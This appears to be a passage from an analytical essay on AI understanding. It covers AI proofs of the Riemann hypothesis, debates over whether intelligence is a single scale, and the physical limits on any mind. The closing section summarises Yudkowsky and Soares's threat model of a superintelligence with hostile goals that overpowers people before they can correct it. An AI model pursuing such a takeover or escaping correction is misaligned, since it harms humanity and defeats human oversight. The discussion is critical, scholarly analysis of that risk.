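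The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, see several close similarities between Claude and their own theory of the brain's global workspace, but also discuss the limits of the comparison. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, cautions that J-space is meant only to approximate the space in which the model thinks.

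J-space covers only some of a model's internal activity. This doesn't show that people couldn't understand the rest, because the method for finding J-space looks for words. What a mind can report about itself is a poor guide to what others could learn about it. For example, people can't report how their brains adjust their posture as they read, but scientists can study how this happens.

### Untranslated or untranslatable?

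Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write about distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and sometimes about concepts that people are incapable of having, which is a very different claim. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), while English uses "blue" for both, but an English speaker can learn the distinction from a few colour samples. Nobody knows what many of the patterns in sperm whale calls are for, but that is no reason to think nobody could find out.

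People can sometimes learn a concept without having it explained in words. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples, even though they never saw a name or definition for its concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture these concepts.

A more informative test would be to find a representation that a model demonstrably uses and then try to teach that concept through examples. Researchers could give the same lessons to people and to another AI that lacked the concept, while a comparison group studied unrelated examples. The teachers could start from concepts that the model shares with people, as Davidson's argument about translation suggests. If the other AI learned quickly and people made no progress even after years of varied teaching, the case for an untranslatable concept would be much stronger.

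The five AlphaZero concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve fall far short of that standard. Each player had limited time and saw only about four worked examples of each concept, so a single lucky or unlucky answer could have changed the result. Those five concepts would be good ones to start with in a longer experiment.

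## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about human understanding?

Mathematics tests human understanding of AI reasoning more sharply than chess, where a player who can't see the point of one of AlphaZero's moves has to rely on the program's record of winning. A theorem can be certain even if nobody understands why it is true. A machine-checked proof can provide this certainty because it is written in a formal language, such as Lean, and a computer program has verified every step. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and mathematicians have been trying to follow the reasoning ever since.

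### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. For a limit of one million, the formula gives 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and this maximum grows only a little faster than the square root of the limit. Without a proof of the hypothesis, nobody could rule out far larger errors at limits too high for any computer to check.

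The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. The points where the zeta function equals zero determine how far the count of primes strays from the estimate. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand them well. All the others lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that thousands of published results assume this.

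### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The code also proved the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the archive had 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours every day would need 99 years to read it all. Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he released no readable version.

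People can know that a Lean proof is valid without reading it. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what found the proof. But a theorem labeled as the Riemann hypothesis might state something else, the code might contain a hidden assumption, or the kernel might have a bug.

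Volunteers dealt with these possibilities within about a day. People had written the formal statement of the hypothesis well before the proof existed, as part of a project that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof. One of them, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes and comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the result (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

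These checks established that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Maier wrote that two days after the announcement, nobody could explain the proof from end to end. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Alpöge's note did not help much. One expert told *Quanta Magazine*'s *Transformation* column that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

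### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. For most of history, mathematicians could prove a theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. Reading a proof also lets people believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it themselves. The AI proof is 17 million lines long, so they have to rely on a computer to check it.

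This describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it works less well as a definition. If the archive is not a proof today, it would become one if somebody explained it clearly next year, even though its text had not changed. Readers also don't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, because Sutherland published instructions for repeating the check, which takes less than four minutes on a large computer. Anyone who repeats it still has to trust the checking program and the hardware, but people who read a long proof on paper also trust their memory and the earlier results it cites. De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians rely on work outside their expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

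It is simpler to say that the archive proves the hypothesis without explaining it. Mathematicians have begun to track this difference. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of an AI-written text they understand.

### Proofs that experts could follow

Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros in the strip keep some fixed distance from its edges but need not lie on the middle line. If all their real parts were below 0.9, for example, the error in counting primes would grow roughly like the limit to the power of 0.9, rather than like its square root. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker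 one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

OpenAI announced the result on 6 October, and by 19 October experts understood the proof. It connected old concepts that nobody had thought to connect, although mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The experts had an advantage because Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of the proof's techniques. A proof built on techniques with no living specialists would probably have taken much longer to understand.

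The AI proof of Erdős problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, is a smaller example. The strategy surprised specialists, but they could follow it once they saw it. As with AlphaGo's Move 37, people had missed an idea they were able to understand.

### How the long proof works

Even the proof of the full hypothesis recognisably builds on earlier human work. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems long ago, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler method. In that setting, the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 5)³ has a zero at x = 5 that counts three times. A polynomial of degree 300 has at most 300 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 30 solutions.

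A repeated zero of a polynomial is easy to recognise because the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes, so for primes up to a million it would have about a thousand links.

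*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well. The estimate uses the theta lifts to put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. This limit holds throughout very long ranges, such as from a million to a billion. Standard analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the middle line would break the limit, so there are none. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs every zero to the right of the line with one to the left, which rules those out as well.

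A specialist can therefore state the plan in a few sentences, and its main idea is an analogy with a known method. Human expertise also seems to have been necessary. Quanta Magazine says this sets the result apart from other recent AI proofs, and Alpöge describes steering Claude towards the right situation before it got ahead of him. The main thing people still can't explain is why the hard estimate is true.

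### Too long or too strange?

The proof might be hard to understand because it is long, or because it relies on ideas that people cannot form. Its length is easy to exaggerate. Alpöge reported that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Maier quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom as saying that this length surprised him more than the claim itself. But Alpöge produced the document for his own amusement and has treated the page count as a joke. He says its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2.

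The code soon became much shorter. The Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes how volunteers first tried to delete whatever the final theorem didn't use. They could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the archive, and the rest built the tools it needed, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, plus explanatory comments and a guide. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the short edition proves exactly the same theorems and passed every check.

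At one line a minute for eight hours a day, someone could now read the proof in 158 days instead of 99 years. Almost all of the original code was in use, yet a tiny fraction of it was enough, so most of the length came from how Claude first wrote the argument, not from the theorem. Jay estimates that the short edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This is a rough figure because it assumes the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's joke document, and compact code may need more explanation per line. A group of specialists could still manage 1,300 pages. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry that about a hundred mathematicians compiled, filled more than 10,000.

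There is no sign so far that the proof contains a concept people cannot form. Every definition in a Lean archive builds on earlier ones, going back to Mathlib, which people wrote. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because people can check every step without understanding the idea behind the proof, like the child who checks a forced checkmate. But the definitions do give mathematicians something to start from.

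Some theorems may have no proof short enough for anyone to read. No general method can calculate, from the length of a statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a computer could settle whether any statement had a proof by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all statements. A future AI could therefore prove a short, simple theorem whose shortest proof would take thousands of lifetimes to read. The Riemann hypothesis is not such a theorem, because it can be proved in 76,000 lines.

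### The comparison with Deep Blue

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach with the way Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue searched much further ahead than any person could. Zador thinks proving a theorem is somewhat similar, because every theorem follows from the axioms and the hard part is finding the steps that lead to it. In mathematics the search has to be wide as well as deep, and only an AI that has learned from the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

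Zador mapped five Lean proofs, two by AI and three by people, onto 35 fields of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranged most widely. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically, largely from the names of files and results. The archive also had to include many theories that Mathlib lacked and that an ordinary paper would just cite, so some of the measured breadth may reflect gaps in Mathlib rather than the way Claude thinks.

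"Brute force" is also misleading if it suggests that Claude tried every possibility. An exhaustive search could not feasibly find even a proof of 1,000 symbols, as Aaronson's example showed, so Claude must have been very good at guessing which paths were worth trying. Zador's comparison is most useful for its claim about breadth. If Claude's advantage was knowing every field at once, then people were unlikely to find the proof but can still learn it one field at a time.

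The mathematician Terence Tao's predictions partly fit this account. Zador reports that in March 2026 Tao said a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, Tao added that the hypothesis was out of reach for current AI. He was wrong about that, but he may have been right that a proof would need a new connection, since according to Zador mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the AI's proof. If the abstraction barrier exists and AI can only recombine human concepts, recombination alone can settle some of the hardest questions people have asked.

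### Digesting the proof

Tao has argued that mathematicians now need to work on "proof digestion", his term for turning a correct proof into one that people understand. When people had to find and check proofs by hand, they usually came to understand them in the process. AI can now do both, which leaves digestion as a separate job. Somebody has to work out which steps matter, simplify them, relate them to what is already known and teach the result to others. Zador's account of understanding suggests why simplifying matters so much. He thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads.

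This work began almost at once. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both produced with the help of three AI systems. The guide restates the argument in the language of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen simpler-looking hypotheses that still need proofs. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge about the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding in to hear it.

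A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It requires only a bound on an average of a certain prime sum, taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz does not derive the arithmetic estimate behind this bound. Holtz and Rubinstein have made the route from the estimate to the hypothesis much easier to follow, but the estimate still depends on the Lean code. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a manuscript from the end of November, may fill this gap, but specialists have had only days to study it.

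AI did much of this work too. Mathematicians still understand the estimate if they can defend it, adapt it and see where it would fail, even if an AI explained it to them. The work would be weaker evidence about human understanding if people merely accepted the simplified version.

### What sort of gap is it?

Specialists had not found the AI proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and Erdős problem 1196, but they could follow the arguments soon after seeing them. These cases show a gap in discovery, but neither amounts to a lasting gap in understanding in practice, let alone in principle.

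There is, for now, a gap in practice with the full Riemann hypothesis. Only fifteen days after the announcement, the code is less than a two-hundredth of its original length, and most of the remaining difficulty is in one estimate. For this to be a gap in principle, experts would have to spend years on the estimate, with patient teaching from AI, and still be unable to see why it holds, while AI systems went on using the same idea to prove new results.

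AI may also produce new proofs before people understand the earlier ones. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the AI company Axiom Math posted a paper on a further extension of the hypothesis, to another family of zeta functions. If new results keep arriving faster than mathematicians can understand them, people will understand a shrinking share of what they know to be true, even if they could learn any one of the proofs.

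## Is intelligence a single scale, and how much does more of it achieve?

People who expect superintelligence to far surpass human thought often picture ability as a single line, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. Some critics reject this picture because minds are good at different things and may have no overall ranking. Others accept that machines could become much better thinkers than people but doubt that this would achieve as much as others expect, because even a perfect thinker has to wait for experiments and work with incomplete information.

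### Bundles of abilities

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, called the ladder of intelligence a myth, like the old idea that evolution climbs towards humans. He argued that if intelligence were one quantity, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. Squirrels can remember for years where they hid several thousand acorns, which people can't, though they are less capable than people in other ways. Kelly thinks every mind is a bundle of separate abilities.

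Kelly expects people to invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, just as aeroplanes fly in a way that no animal does. He calls the likely result "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it. So he accepts a difference in kind but denies that it would make machines superior. His objection is a bigger problem for the view that a superintelligence would only have more of what we have, because that view assumes intelligence is a quantity.

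Kelly doubts that any machine will beat us at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. But trade-offs only limit what engineers can do with a given amount of resources. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with hundreds of chips that did nothing but chess. An ordinary phone now plays better than Deep Blue did, and also shows maps and plays music. A phone that only played chess might play better still, but a human opponent would lose to either phone.

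### Does Bostrom's argument need a scale?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised a similar objection to Bostrom's forecasts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book (Davis, 2014). In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. This makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Davis accepted that Bostrom would call treating it as one a simplification, but argued that important conclusions depend on it, above all the expectation that machines will go quickly from human level to far beyond.

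Rob Bensinger replied the following February in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations and says a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. Bostrom also says that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might just be extremely good at intelligence tests.

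Bensinger preferred a version of the argument that the philosopher David Chalmers wrote without the word "intelligence". It applies Good's reasoning to programming ability, and adds that if better programming tends to bring better reasoning of other kinds, all these abilities will grow together. The forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* treats intelligence as a vector (a list of separate values) and also expects fast progress unless the abilities that drive further improvement run into obstacles. Its author concedes that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger if it had considered more than one dimension.

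These replies show that the argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. They depend instead on progress in programming carrying over to biology, engineering or persuasion. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect the same of machines. The replies therefore only partly answer Davis's doubt about the speed of the process.

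### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" at it because we can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

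Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the human brain can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. His claim about what the brain can learn is close to the hardware part of Deutsch's argument, and likewise doesn't show what a brain can do in a lifetime.

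LeCun and three co-authors made that point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). With limited memory, time and attention, they wrote, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The arithmetic supports them. A rule that turns ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer has to cover 1,024 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. No brain or machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to learn them matters little.

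Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. If a binary sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 1 and every continuation is equally likely, guessing 1 next will be right half the time, and so will guessing 0. But the real world has regularities, so one method can be much better than another across a very wide range of real tasks. The Legg-Hutter score builds in such an assumption by giving simple tasks more weight.

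Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialized systems to perform best, since an AI that predicts protein structures should not also have to do laundry. But they allow engineers to combine specialized systems into larger ones, and DeepMind's definition of ASI also allows a collective. LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree about the word "general" and about how to build such a system, but both positions leave open the possibility of machines that outdo people at every task.

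### Humanity's First Exam

Today's models are uneven in ability. On 24 November 2026, four days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Google team published *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

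The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with it than with text.

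Random errors would explain much of the fall from about 97% to 86%, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose their original questions from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. The five best models gave at least one right answer in every family, which suggests that they have the abilities but use them unreliably.

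Still, a human mathematician who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have no trouble counting mugs. The tasks hardest for machines are often not the hardest for people, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. This is good evidence against a single scale that orders both human and machine minds. It also suggests that the models' abilities depend on one another in different ways from ours, though a mind can be organised differently and still have no ideas that we couldn't learn.

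### Better at everything without a scale

Calling a machine "smarter than humans" doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If it did, Kelly would be right to conclude that the phrase is meaningless. Suppose we rate minds from 0 to 10 on biology, programming and negotiation, and the best people score 5 on each. One machine scores 8, 6 and 9, and another scores 6, 9 and 7. We can't say which machine is more intelligent without deciding how much each ability counts, but both are better than people because they score higher on all three. The usual definitions of ASI likewise require a system to exceed humans on virtually all tasks, without combining the results into one score.

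Genewein and colleagues think the capabilities of real systems may stay uneven, and that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. A machine whose weakest ability has only just passed ours will probably be far ahead at its strongest, so machines and people may never be roughly equal. If vision or reliability improves slowly, a system could fall short of the definition of ASI for years while outdoing every research group in mathematics.

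### Waiting for experiments

A machine could surpass us at every mental task and still achieve less than its admirers expect. Davis pointed out that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but are not correspondingly more powerful, and suggested that a supercomputer might have a similarly limited advantage over us. Bensinger answered that a millionfold gain in speed is much larger than any difference between mammals. Such a gain would also be difficult to evolve, so we can infer little from its absence in nature about what engineers can build. But he accepted that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might take a machine longer than the thinking.

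Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so experiments on ageing take months or years however clever the biologist is. Simulations help, but they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody then has to check at the speed of the real thing that the omission didn't matter. Kelly adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

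That last claim goes too far, because Einstein based general relativity largely on facts that physicists already knew. Good thinkers also need fewer experiments. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely, and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question and takes a month. A scientist who tests one explanation at a time will need about 500,000 experiments on average, which would take more than 40,000 years. A scientist who can always design an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations will need about 20, which would take less than two years, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

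If the first scientist thought a million times faster but designed experiments no better, the work would still take 40,000 years. The time saved in this case comes from thinking better rather than faster. But no mind could reliably find the answer with fewer than about 20 experiments, because a yes-or-no result can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory of AIXI sets a similar limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data.

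### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal even though both transformed society. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

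"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most of the control people have gained over their surroundings since prehistoric times came from technology, not biology. It concludes that an AI system should be compared with a person who has good tools, including other AI, rather than with an unaided brain. For example, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any unaided accountant, but accountants can use calculators in their work.

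Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to do better. In many tasks, skilled people are already close to the best possible result, and chance causes most of the remaining error. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrow, so an AI that far surpassed people at ordinary persuasion would not refute it.

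Comparing AI with people who have tools is fair as long as the people contribute something. A grandmaster who consults the best chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, so a match between that grandmaster and the program would in effect be the program against itself. Narayanan expects people to keep contributing in most jobs. In an online note, he argues that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. For example, he says that companies where AI now writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

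This evidence is useful for understanding present-day AI, but less so for ASI. A system that far exceeded humans at virtually all mental work would also be better at the work between tasks, so people would be a bottleneck only if they chose to stay involved or the law required it. Narayanan himself says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

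### How much room is there above the experts?

When chance causes most of the error in a forecast, even perfect judgement can improve it only slightly. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster, who always says 70%, will average 0.21, while someone who always says 60% will average 0.22. The perfect forecaster's remaining error is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it.

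But the 70% depends on how much forecasters can learn from the evidence. Someone who notices a pattern in the polls that everyone else missed may be able to say 95% and be right 95% of the time, which gives an average score of about 0.05. So human forecasters may be limited by how they use evidence as well as by chance in the world.

In a review of research on expertise, Sotala argues that it is possible to perform considerably better than humans, while accepting that prediction has real limits. Experts recognise patterns, as the fire lieutenant did, and mentally simulate what would happen next. Machines need not share human limits on these skills. A firefighter sees a limited number of fires in a career, and nobody can track many interacting parts in their head at once. A machine could learn from far more cases and run much larger simulations.

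The review also draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers predicted world events. The most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Ordinary forecasters were evidently well short of the limit of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters may be much closer to it, but comparing people with each other can't show how close.

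A small advantage can add up to a large one if a machine can use it many times. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets can expect to be only 0.4 stakes ahead after ten bets. After 10,000 independent bets, they can expect to be 400 stakes ahead, with only about one chance in 30,000 of having lost money overall. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is little room to improve on a single forecast, an AI that made millions of forecasts could still gain an enormous advantage in markets or insurance.

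### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list several limits that would apply to it.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computing needs, and how much information fits into a finite space |
| Real time | Experiments on things that nobody can simulate accurately, such as organisms, economies and the weather |
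| Handling matter | Which arrangements of matter are possible at all, and how quickly anyone can build them |
| Ignorance | How precisely anyone can measure, predict and control events |
| Complexity | Which problems a machine can solve in a feasible number of steps |
| Logic | Which questions have an answer that any procedure can find |

Kelly asked why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. The physical limits on computing do not support that idea. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase nearly seven billion trillion bits a second at that minimum. Bostrom estimates that signals in the brain give off more than a million times as much heat as physics requires.

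The speed of light limits very fast minds more than slower ones. A message needs at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do. A superintelligence spread across the planet could not think as a single mind at that speed. Its parts would have to work independently for long stretches and then compare results.

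### A million times better, a month further

Some systems put a limit on prediction because small errors in them grow exponentially. Scientists call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. After *t* days, an initial error *e* has grown to:

*e* × 2^(*t*/1.5)

Suppose also that the first temperature measurement is off by 0.1 degrees, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by 5 degrees. The error then has to grow 50-fold, which takes between five and six doublings, or about 8.5 days. If the first measurement were a million times more accurate, the error would need about 20 more doublings to reach 0.1 degrees, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. At 1.5 days each, they would take 30 days.

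| Improvement in measurement | Forecast remains useful for |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 days |
| 1,000 times | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 38 days |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 53 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the weather forecast by the same 15 days. To forecast the temperature on a particular day a year ahead, the measurement would have to be more than 10⁷¹ times better, which no instrument could achieve. A superintelligence might improve the measurement by combining readings from existing instruments more cleverly, but it could not change how fast the errors grow, because that depends on the atmosphere. In this case, even a vast gain in speed, memory or quality of thought achieves little.

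### Where approximation is enough

Genewein and colleagues caution that general limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement is possible. None of the limits they list settles whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Complexity theory, for example, mostly describes the worst case, and practical methods often do much better by accepting an approximate answer. Finding the best way to fold a chain of molecules is infeasible in the worst case, even in simplified models, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but programmers can prove that many individual programs do.

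Many useful questions about chaotic systems can also still be answered. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next February, but records show roughly how often it rains there in February, and that is enough to plan drains. Somebody who can keep intervening needs even less foresight. A pilot corrects the aircraft's course after each gust of wind and doesn't have to predict every one. If errors double every 1.5 days and someone corrects them once a day, they never grow very large. A machine that could observe and respond quickly might therefore control many things it could not predict far ahead.

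This requires a means of intervening that is strong enough to change the outcome. A superintelligence could not steer a hurricane just by understanding it. The limits on prediction matter most when a decision that nobody can correct later depends on the details of a distant event, as when a government must choose now which stretch of coast to evacuate in six weeks.

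## Does the danger of superintelligence depend on a difference in kind?

A machine might be able to overpower people even if, like them, it can't forecast next month's weather. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. They expect it to win by means that people could not foresee, which sounds like a claim about a difference in kind.

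For their conclusion to hold, a superintelligence would have to have goals that conflict with human survival, people would have to miss this or fail to correct it in time, and the machine would have to win once it acted. Thinking in ways that people can't follow would not by itself give a machine hostile goals, but it might make such goals harder to detect and an attack harder to stop.

### Cavalry, guns and refrigerators

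*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they compare a war against a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, describes two more of their examples, the Aztecs facing guns and an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence would use technology that people had not thought possible, but they say which technology is a "hard call" and don't claim to know.

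But the losers in these examples lack only knowledge, like the 11th-century people shown an air conditioner. The examples therefore suggest that better knowledge is enough for an overwhelming victory. That makes the danger more plausible, but it also means that it doesn't require a difference in kind.

The Spanish conquests suggest that even the difference in knowledge need not be very large. Kokotajlo (2020) points out that the conquistadors' technological advantage "was not huge", yet small forces quickly took over large regions. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* attributes Cortés's victory over the Aztecs to good timing and to alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Strange weapons may therefore have mattered less than the comparison with guns implies. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, so we can't infer from these cases how often a modest advantage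 is enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares use three engineering comparisons to argue that people would fail to correct a dangerous machine in time. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand intelligent opponents who look for unusual weaknesses. These difficulties don't depend on a difference in kind, since they arise even with probes and reactors, which engineers understand well. Kraus objects that such analogies can mislead because AI has no clear precedent.

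### Expecting to lose without foreseeing the moves

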